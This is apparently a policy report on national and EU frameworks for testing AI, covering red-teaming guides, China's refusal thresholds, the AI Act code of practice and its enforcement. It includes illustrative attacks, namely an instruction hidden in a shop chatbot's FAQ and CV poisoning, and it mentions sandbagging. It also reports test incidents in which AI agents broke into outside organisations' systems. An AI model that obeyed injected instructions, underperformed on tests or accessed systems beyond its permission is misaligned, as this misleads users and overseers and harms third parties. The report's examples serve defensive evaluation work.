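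Language models needed different tests, so in May 2025 IMDA published a draft starter kit for testing applications that use them. It covered four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, leaks of confidential data and vulnerability to malicious prompts. The kit is for testing the finished application, which matters because a company can make a good model unreliable by connecting it to an outdated price list, or reduce the risk of leaks by not giving the model access to confidential files.

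In early 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, a body it set up, also ran a pilot that paired companies using AI with specialist testers. The pilot led to the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a continuing programme of the same kind. Such trials can show which tests are practical. For example, a hospital that uses AI to summarise patients' records needs to know whether the summaries leave out allergies. A general benchmark won't measure this, and doctors may have to write the test cases and mark the answers. That costs far more than running a public benchmark, so a standard that required it would be hard on small clinics.

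Japan's AI Safety Institute concentrated on how to organise an attack. Its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety*, first published in September 2024, is voluntary and divides an exercise into three phases with 15 steps:

1. **Preparation (steps 1–5).** The organisation sets up a team, finds the money and any outside experts, writes a plan, prepares a test environment and agrees whom to alert if something goes wrong.
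2. **Attack (steps 6–10).** The team works out what harm could occur, turns each risk into one or more specific attacks, carries them out and keeps records.
3. **Improvement (steps 11–15).** The team analyses the results and reports them, and the organisation plans repairs, makes them and follows up.

Suppose a shop has a chatbot that looks up its returns policy in a list of frequently asked questions. The risk is that the chatbot will promise customers something the shop doesn't offer. One attack would be to hide an instruction in the list telling the chatbot to say that all returns are free. If the attack works, the shop might restrict who can edit the list, and the team would then repeat the attack. The guide does well at linking risks to attacks and repairs in this way. Like the ETSI standard, it doesn't set a number of attacks or an acceptable success rate.

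The Japan AI Safety Institute doesn't expect red-teaming to catch everything. Its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) counts the guide among its preventive measures and argues that organisations also need to prepare for failures. It assesses their preparation by whether staff can see what the system is doing and why, and whether they can stop or isolate the faulty part. If the shop can only switch off the whole chatbot and has no record of who changed the returns policy, it can stop the false promises but loses the service, and it might not find the cause.

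The book illustrates the benefits with three fictional incidents that end well once a company has these abilities. The examples explain the idea clearly but aren't evidence that it works. The book also builds on NIST's incident response guide and Cyber AI Profile, so the American guidelines have had some influence without going through ISO.

### China's question counts and pass rates

China has gone furthest in setting numerical requirements for tests. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003) in February 2024. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

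TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial offences, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in services such as medical advice. The first group covers calls to overthrow the state as well as terrorism and pornography, so "security" in this standard includes political censorship.

The provider builds its own collections of test questions and must reach these thresholds:

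| Test | Size of the collection | Minimum sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | At least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | At least 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should? | At least 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Is the training data acceptable? | The whole training set | 4,000 items checked by people | At least 96% acceptable |

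Providers also have to check the answers and training data with software. The two refusal tests complement each other, because a chatbot that refuses everything would score 100% on the first and fail the second. The questions a chatbot should answer include ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't block every sensitive subject.

The numbers make the result easy to check, but give an impression of more precision than the test has. If 900 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, the standard error is

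√(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or about 1 point,

so the 95% confidence interval for similar questions is roughly 88% to 92%. A larger problem is that providers write the questions. One company can choose blunt requests for illegal content that almost any model would refuse, while another includes carefully disguised ones. The second company's model could be safer and still get the lower score. A regulator can reduce this problem by testing the model with questions of its own, which the provider hasn't seen.

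The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so compliance is formally voluntary. But under rules in force since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. Providers use the TC260 requirements to prepare for the assessment, and one that ignored them would struggle to get its service approved. The rules do not cover systems that a company uses only internally.

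| | Singapore | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Testing tools and finished applications | Organising a red-teaming exercise | Content, refusals and training data |
| Number of tests fixed? | No | No | Yes |
| Required score? | No | No | Yes |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary in form; regulators rely on it |

An international standard that adopted China's thresholds would probably fail in SC 42, because other countries would reject the list of political risks and many companies would oppose any fixed pass rate. Countries could more easily agree on the form of the test. For instance, a standard could require testers to measure both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, and let each country decide which answers are harmful.

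### How to tell whether a standard works

A low number of prompts or a high pass mark matters little if the standard changes nothing. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report that NIST commissioned, Julia Lane (2026) found no formal or shared method for measuring the effects of AI standards. Lane, a professor emerita at New York University who has worked on evaluating public programmes, proposes borrowing methods that economists use to study aid projects and social policy.

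Her starting point is a "theory of change", an account of how a standard is supposed to lead to a result. For a red-teaming standard, it might run as follows:

- **Inputs:** experts' time, existing research and comments from the public.
- **Activities:** meetings, drafting and votes.
- **Output:** the published standard.
- **Outcomes:** companies adopt it and find more weaknesses before release.
- **Goals:** fewer people suffer harm, and companies can launch useful products with more confidence.

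Standards bodies control only the first three. They often treat publication as the end of the job, but a standard has no effect if nobody reads it. Lane therefore treats adoption as the main outcome to measure. He suggests counting purchases, downloads and citations, surveying possible users, and checking whether companies' published documents follow the standard. Each measure has weaknesses. For example, a consultant may download a standard only to write a blog post, and a company may copy its vocabulary without running any tests. A growing market for certificates would be another sign of adoption, since companies rarely pay for an audit unless they or their customers want the result.

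To find the effect of adoption, an evaluator needs to estimate what would have happened without the standard. Suppose that serious failures at companies that adopt it fall from 10 to 6 a year for every 100 AI systems. Over the same period they fall from 12 to 9 at similar companies that don't adopt it, perhaps because models have improved. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

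(6 − 10) − (9 − 12) = −4 + 3 = −1.

The standard prevented about one failure per 100 systems, and a simple comparison of before and after would have exaggerated its effect fourfold.

Even this estimate is correct only if both groups would have improved equally without the standard. Lane points out that companies that take part in standards work may differ from the rest. A company with a large safety team is more likely to adopt a red-teaming standard, and its failures might have fallen faster anyway. Evaluators can compare companies that were similar before the standard, or study companies that adopted it for a reason unrelated to safety, such as one state's purchasing rules.

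Choosing what to count is just as hard. The number of known faults may rise when a standard works, because better red-teaming should uncover more of them. A fairer comparison would have the same outside team attack both groups' systems with the same budget.

The slow pace of standards work adds to the difficulty. Lane notes that investments in agricultural research most often took 11 to 20 years to pay off, though AI may produce results sooner. Few models will still be in use after even five years. She also accepts that some evaluations will be impossible because there are too few cases or too many other changes. Cost is less of an obstacle than it seems. Lane mentions a proposed US research computing programme with a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. A government taskforce recommended that the programme spend $5 million a year, a little over 1% of its budget, on outside evaluation.

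Her report is a proposal and contains no results for any AI standard. At one point she also claims that standards developed with their future users "inevitably" increase innovation and trust, but an evaluation should test whether they do. Elsewhere she acknowledges that standards can do harm, for example when a government uses them to keep out foreign products. The approach would be most useful if SC 42 began collecting data before it finishes Parts 7 and 8, because nobody can measure afterward how companies tested their systems before then.

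### Who influences the texts

The US government says it aims to dominate international AI standards, and it has some advantages in SC 42. ANSI runs the secretariat, and an American leads the working group on data. American companies also send many experts, and a completed zero draft would give the United States a text to start from.

China has been expanding its role in international AI standards. 付 (2026) reports in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* that in November 2026 the country's market regulator described a change from "active participation" to leadership. China leads work on 29 general standards and is promoting 49 more for particular industries, such as manufacturing and water supply. One standard it led, ISO/IEC 5259-4 on data quality, was published in 2024.

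*我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (王 and 曹, 2026) cites the regulator's figures, which show that China has almost 400 registered experts in ISO and IEC's work on AI. They also show that China has 155 registrations in SC 42, with at least one in every working group, though one person can hold several registrations.

These figures reflect effort more than control. Leading a project means writing and revising the text, and a good editor can influence it a great deal. But the count of 29 includes glossaries as well as testing standards, with equal weight, and some of the projects may fail. Neither China nor the United States can get a text approved alone. If 36 national bodies voted on a Technical Specification, 24 would have to vote in favour, and each country would have one vote.

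Company employees also take part in SC 42's work. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange* (2026), speakers at an event during the committee's April 2026 meeting included the head of its working group on trustworthiness, who works for Huawei in Ireland, and staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. A multinational can have experts in several national delegations. Its interests may also differ from its government's, since a company that sells in both China and the United States would prefer a single test for both markets.

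Whether foreign influence is a problem depends on the text. A sound formula for measuring errors in data is useful whichever country drafted it, but a definition of harmful content can carry a government's political views into other countries' purchasing rules. China's proposed guide to the risks of generative AI covers deepfakes and poisoned models, which worry most governments. BSI lists a project with nearly the same title, ISO/IEC 25568, as a complement to Singapore's testing proposal, so the two may eventually be used together, one to describe risks and the other to explain how to test for them.

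A government that dislikes the direction of SC 42 can also work through another standards body. In March 2025 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, issued its own benchmark criteria for large models, *Assessment criteria for foundation models*, which cover abilities such as reasoning and knowledge as well as reliability and robustness. Competition between organisations can speed up their work, but it may leave companies with two international texts on the same subject.

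Poorer countries have much less influence in any of these places. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists 25 full members and one observer for the May 2026 meeting of SC 42's parent committee in São Paulo. Twelve of the full members were from western and northern Europe, two were from Africa (Nigeria and South Africa), and none was a low-income country. Kenya, which translated and marked tests for the government institutes' joint exercises, was not on the list. SC 42's membership is not identical, but its members face the same costs.

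There is also little sign of civil society groups. The liaison organisations on the São Paulo list were other standards bodies and the European Commission, and no consumer, labour or civil rights group had a named speaker at the April event in Singapore. National delegations may include members of such groups, and a side event is only a rough guide to who writes the standards. Still, the people most likely to notice that a hiring or benefits system fails a minority have little opportunity to propose a test for that failure.

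Money explains much of this. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for Part 2 of the testing series, whereas ETSI's standards are free. *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (Galvez, 2026) reports that officials at the April meeting called inclusive participation key to the adoption of standards. The organisers held workshops for Southeast Asian countries and for officials from 15 countries. But a workshop lasts a few days, while a project like Part 8 can take three years, and somebody has to pay the expert's salary during that time.

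## The European Union's code of practice and cybersecurity standards

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to test them. It also requires companies to make AI systems for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, accurate, robust and secure. The Act leaves most of the technical details to other documents. A code of practice from July 2025 covers the models. European standards are meant to cover the sensitive systems, but the latest public version of the cybersecurity standard is a draft from May 2026.

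### What the AI Act requires

The strictest rules for models, in Article 55, apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model that three government institutes tested together in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

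6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵.

That is nearly four times the threshold. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, so a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can include a capable model that falls below the threshold.

The "provider", usually the developer that puts the model on the EU market, must:

- evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including documented adversarial testing;
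- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attackers.

The "standardised protocols" in the first duty barely exist yet, so a provider has to choose its own and defend the choice.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems, which include those for hiring, education, biometric identification and access to essential services, to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state each system's accuracy in its instructions and test the system against measures and thresholds they set in advance. The Act sets no minimum score. It is more specific about cybersecurity risks, and names data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality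 and flaws in the model.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules would have applied.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
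| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| The same duties for models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay can affect some systems for longer than 16 months because the rules include a grace period. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes this period, under which high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply generally don't have to meet them until their design changes significantly. A company that launches hiring software for private employers in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without meeting Article 15.

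### How independent experts wrote the code

The Act required the AI Office to have a code of practice ready by 2 May 2025. The Office appointed 13 independent experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The experts finished the code on 10 July, ten weeks late, and on 1 August the Commission and the member states' AI Board judged it adequate. The duties that the code explains took effect the next day.

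The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models have systemic risk. That chapter contains ten commitments, some of which concern the company more than the model. Commitment 8, for example, requires signatories to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment and adds a checklist, which suggests that providers needed help with it.

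Xinhua, the Chinese news agency, reported that more than 180 organisations had signed a different voluntary code under the Act, one that helps companies meet the transparency requirements for AI-generated content (*EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Far fewer companies make models with systemic risk.

### Model evaluations under the code

Signatories must examine four risks for every model the chapter covers: that it helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; that it escapes human control; that it makes cyberattacks easier; and that it manipulates people on a large scale. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

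They can choose among benchmarks, red-teaming, uplift studies, simulations and other methods, as long as the evaluation is rigorous. The code breaks rigour into three parts. An evaluation has internal validity if a fault in the test didn't cause the result, external validity if the result also holds outside the test, and reproducibility if someone else could get the same result. The misnamed file in the government institutes' hacking puzzle was a failure of internal validity.

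Evaluators must also try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out a dangerous ability. They must guard against "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse than it can because it is being tested. NIST's draft on misuse contains similar advice about effort.

The provider decides how much risk is too much. It defines levels of risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, adds a safety margin and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose two companies find that their models let a novice complete 12 of the 20 steps in a simulated attack. One has set its limit at 10 steps and delays the release, while the other has set it at 15 and goes ahead. Both could be following the code. But the second company would have to send its reasoning to the AI Office in a "model report", and the Office could challenge the limit, which NIST can't do to a company that uses its guidelines.

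### Outside evaluators

Besides testing a model themselves, signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it for systemic risk. There are two exceptions. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar model that has already been through the full process. It can also skip it if it searched early and found nobody suitable, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then count the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty.

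The second exception is necessary because few organisations can test a model for nuclear or biological risks, and they may all be busy at the same time. But a provider can make its search more likely to fail by offering poor pay and a tight schedule. The AI Office could discourage this by asking to see the provider's call for evaluators and the replies.

After a model's release, signatories also give independent evaluators free access to it, including versions with few safeguards, to help find risks that the first tests missed. They promise not to sue or block evaluators who follow the agreed rules. American developers waive their terms of service for the US government's testing center under voluntary agreements, and the code gives private researchers a similar protection.

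### Protecting the weights

A model's weights are its parameters, stored in files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. Signatories must set a "security goal" that names the attackers they intend to keep out. These have to include outside criminals and dishonest employees, at a minimum. The code then lists protections, among them:

- a register of every device and place where the weights are stored;
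- encryption of the files;
- tight limits on which people and programs can read the weights;
- background checks on staff with access;
- outside security reviews and red-teaming of the company's own defences.

A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. This lets it adapt the rules to its own data centres, but an assessor has to judge whether the substitute is as good.

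The code exempts a model from its security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning resembles NIST's idea of marginal risk, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. The exemption also means that releasing an open model can loosen the requirements on other companies. If ten companies each guard a model under this commitment and an eleventh releases the weights of a model more capable than six of theirs, the code would allow those six companies to relax their protection, though the Act itself would still require an "adequate" level.

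### Who signed and who refused

The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Microsoft and IBM also signed. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter and called other parts of the code harmful to innovation.

Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The complaint about going beyond the Act has some substance. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, mention "internal or independent external testing", so the law seems to let companies choose, while the code normally requires both. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, since a company that rejects the code has to work out for itself what "adequate" and "state of the art" mean.

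Meta still has to meet the Act's requirements. Signing the code doesn't prove that a company keeps its promises. In July 2026 OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code (Daws (2026), *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Such an account helps outsiders compare the company's promises with its conduct, but the AI Office has to decide whether the work is good enough.

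### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models through the AI Office. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

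The European Commission described these powers as a second resort. It prefers "technical compliance dialogues", in which the Office and a provider discuss how the provider assesses its risks. The Commission had held these dialogues for a year before it could fine providers.

Formal action began on 24 August, three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect, when the AI Office sent its first requests for information, according to a lawyer who represents providers (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. A Commission spokesman said more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests (Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

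Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Office had asked more than 30 companies about copyright, but only some developers of the most advanced models about security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Office wanted to know how these developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Those subjects closely match the code's safety and security chapter, so signatories should already have had most of the answers.

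The Office then turned to two incidents from the summer. During tests, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three other organisations' systems. The Office found that the documents volunteered by the two companies were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells a Euronews report. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

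It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Lawyers dispute its scope, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that the exclusion covers security tests of an unreleased model.

The exclusion is less of an obstacle if the model, or a closely related one, was already on sale. The provider then had a duty to assess the risks of the model on sale, and the incident is evidence of how well it did so. The Commission's case would be harder for a model that nobody outside the company could use. The Commission could also argue that the break-in at another company was testing in "real world conditions", which the exclusion doesn't cover, but this argument is weaker because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose,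 and an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition.

The EU says the law is strong enough because companies must assess and reduce risks or face large fines or bans (AFP, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Digital Journal, 2026). But Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that the incidents had shown current safeguards to be "entirely inadequate" (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Both views can be true, because a regulator can have ample powers that it has not yet used to change anything.

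The Office also has few staff. Forty of its 140 staff worked on AI safety when Virkkunen answered a question from the European Parliament, according to Agence Europe. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Its staff can read reports and question weak ones, but they can't repeat every provider's tests. Draft rules from October would, however, give the Office five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

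### The Commission's request for standards

The EU regulates high-risk AI systems the way it usually regulates products, with general requirements set in law and technical details supplied by harmonised standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards by April 2025 on ten subjects, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, missed that date by a wide margin. On 30 October 2025, its draft on quality management, prEN 18286, reached the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment and vote. The draft's catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, lists planned publication for 31 January 2027. The drafts on cybersecurity and on risk management (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)) only reached enquiry in May 2026. If they also take 15 months from enquiry to publication, they will come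 out in August 2027, less than four months before the first high-risk rules apply. The Commission would still have to check them and cite them in the Official Journal.

Part of the delay came from how the work was set up. The Commission made its request more than a year before the AI Act became law, so the committee started work on requirements that could still change. The committee also had to write several standards at once and make them fit together. Most of its experts are company employees whose employers let them spend a few hours a week on the work, and the national bodies of 34 countries vote on the standards.

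The subject also made the standards harder to write. Standards for machinery can draw on decades of accidents and measurements, but nobody has comparable experience of how hiring software fails. Many existing AI standards serve a different purpose from the Act, so the committee had to write more from scratch.

To catch up, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures that allow a draft to go straight to publication after a successful enquiry vote, and aimed to deliver the standards by the end of 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. This skips a second vote but gives national bodies one fewer chance to catch mistakes. If the standards still come too late, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which have a similar legal effect.

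### The draft cybersecurity standard

The draft standard prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026)) is meant to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which covers cybersecurity for high-risk systems. It deals only with weaknesses specific to AI and leaves passwords, networks and servers to ordinary security standards. In Germany, the enquiry on the draft lasted until 15 July 2026 (DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026)).

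A provider first describes how and where its system will work, then identifies the vulnerabilities, threats and risks that matter there. For each of the five kinds of attack named in the Act, it chooses measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. Take the recruitment agency from the earlier example, which sneaks a phrase into good candidates' CVs so that the retrained hiring model will favour anyone who uses it. The company might respond as follows:

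| Aim | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Limit how many training records can come from one agency |
| Detect | Search for phrases that predict success suspiciously well |
| Respond | Stop retraining and return to the previous model |
| Resolve | Remove the agency's records and train again |
| Control | Have a recruiter review every candidate the model ranks highly |

The drafters accept that nobody can eliminate all the risks, so the last measure is useful because it limits the damage even if the others fail.

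A separate clause on testing covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, leaks of confidential information and exploitation of the model, as well as red-teaming that combines several attacks. Providers have to consider how much an attacker knows and when in a system's life to test it. Another section covers acceptance criteria, and the committee promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. Clear criteria would be a real advance on ETSI's EN 304 223, under which two organisations can make very different efforts and both claim to comply.

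One of the draft's principles, however, lets a provider replace a technique that isn't "reasonably attainable" with another and justify the choice in the documentation. This is sensible when defences change every few months, but its effect depends largely on who decides what is attainable. A small firm might be unable to afford large-scale adversarial testing, even though the risk to its job applicants would be the same.

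The draft also covers generative AI only briefly, in about one page out of more than 50. That may be enough for a traditional system that scores loan applications, but it is harder to justify for a hiring tool built on a language model, because a candidate could hide an instruction to the model in a CV.

### One company's choices

Suppose a company trains a model above the compute threshold and also sells hiring software built on it. It has different options for the two products:

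| Evidence | For the model | For the hiring software | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | None available | prEN 18282, once final and cited | Presumption of compliance with the requirements it covers |
| Code of practice | Available | Doesn't apply | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption |
| The company's own evidence | Allowed | Allowed | The company has to show that its methods satisfy the law |

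Once the company signs the code for its model, its talks with the AI Office can focus on whether it has kept its commitments. If the Office finds its biology tests too weak, signing won't protect it, although the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. A rival that hasn't signed might run the same tests, but it would also have to explain why they are adequate, and the Commission has warned that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and access.

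The company can't use the code for the hiring software. It could follow EN 304 223, get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and commission a red-teaming exercise. These would be useful evidence, but a regulator could still ask why they amount to an "appropriate" level of security. If the Commission cites the final version of prEN 18282 and the company follows it, the regulator would have to presume that the software meets Article 15(5). The regulator could still challenge the software, for example after a successful attack, but it would need evidence that the company had fallen short.

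The presumption is also narrow. If the software rejects good candidates because it misreads foreign qualifications, the problem is accuracy, and a cybersecurity standard doesn't help the company.

For some products, harmonised standards also affect who carries out the assessment. Makers of remote biometric identification systems may assess their own products only if they have fully applied the relevant standards, and must otherwise pay an outside body to do it. Makers of hiring software may assess their own products whether or not they use the standards. A missing standard can therefore cost a face recognition company much more than a maker of hiring software.

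### The arguments over speed

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the EU to pause the main obligations for two years. They argued that companies couldn't prepare for rules whose details didn't exist. The EU accepted much of this argument for high-risk systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim of the postponement was to give companies the standards and guidelines before they had to comply.

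Opponents reply that the delay harms the people affected by a bad system. An applicant rejected by faulty software in 2027 does not benefit from a better standard in 2028. Opponents also argue that companies can do a good deal without a standard, such as measuring how often their software is wrong.

Both sides have a point, but making the law wait for the standards gives companies an incentive to work slowly, since they supply many of the experts who write the standards. The Commission originally proposed that the rules start once the standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which removes that incentive.

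The code took just over nine months from the first meeting of all participants to the final text, because 13 experts drafted it and didn't need a consensus. JTC 21 took three years to bring its cybersecurity standard to a first public vote. Rules made by the faster method have a weaker legal effect, and there is less assurance that the people affected by them agreed to them.

### Industry influence

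Industry influenced both texts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that model developers had attended special workshops with the experts drafting the code, while most civil society groups could only submit comments and join larger meetings. It also found that more than half of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies.

The usual reply, as with the NIST consortium, is that the drafters need the developers' expertise. That justifies consulting developers, though not necessarily in separate meetings. Meta's refusal to sign the final code also suggests that developers didn't get everything they wanted. Standards have a further safeguard, because the Commission can decline to cite a text that doesn't meet the law. Consumer groups and trade unions can also take part in the drafting, but they have far fewer experts to send.

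An advisory forum on the Act is more evenly balanced. In November it elected one co-chair from a civil liberties group and one from an AI company, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). But the forum has no vote on the standards.

### Can ISO and IEC standards serve EU law?

Adopting international standards would have been quicker, and companies that sell worldwide would prefer to follow one set of rules. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023) that general standards for information security and quality management could reduce some of the risks of AI if companies had guidance on applying them.

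The main objection to ISO/IEC 42001 resembles the one to EN 304 223. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation manages risks according to its own objectives, whereas the AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 is therefore writing a separate quality management standard for the Act.

The cybersecurity draft borrows definitions from ISO and IEC, including the one for data poisoning, but doesn't require anyone to follow an international standard. Some of the borrowed wording still reflects an older focus on organizations. The introduction warns of harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, while a note to the definition of cybersecurity risk refers to harm "to an organization". The committee should correct this inconsistency, which would take only a few words.

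Using international standards also raises the problem of charging for access. DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft of prEN 18282, and ISO and IEC also fund much of their work by selling standards. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in access to them. ISO and IEC later sued the Commission over free access to standards containing their material. If they won, people such as job applicants might have to buy the standards meant to protect them, while a loss might make ISO and IEC less willing to let Europe use their texts.
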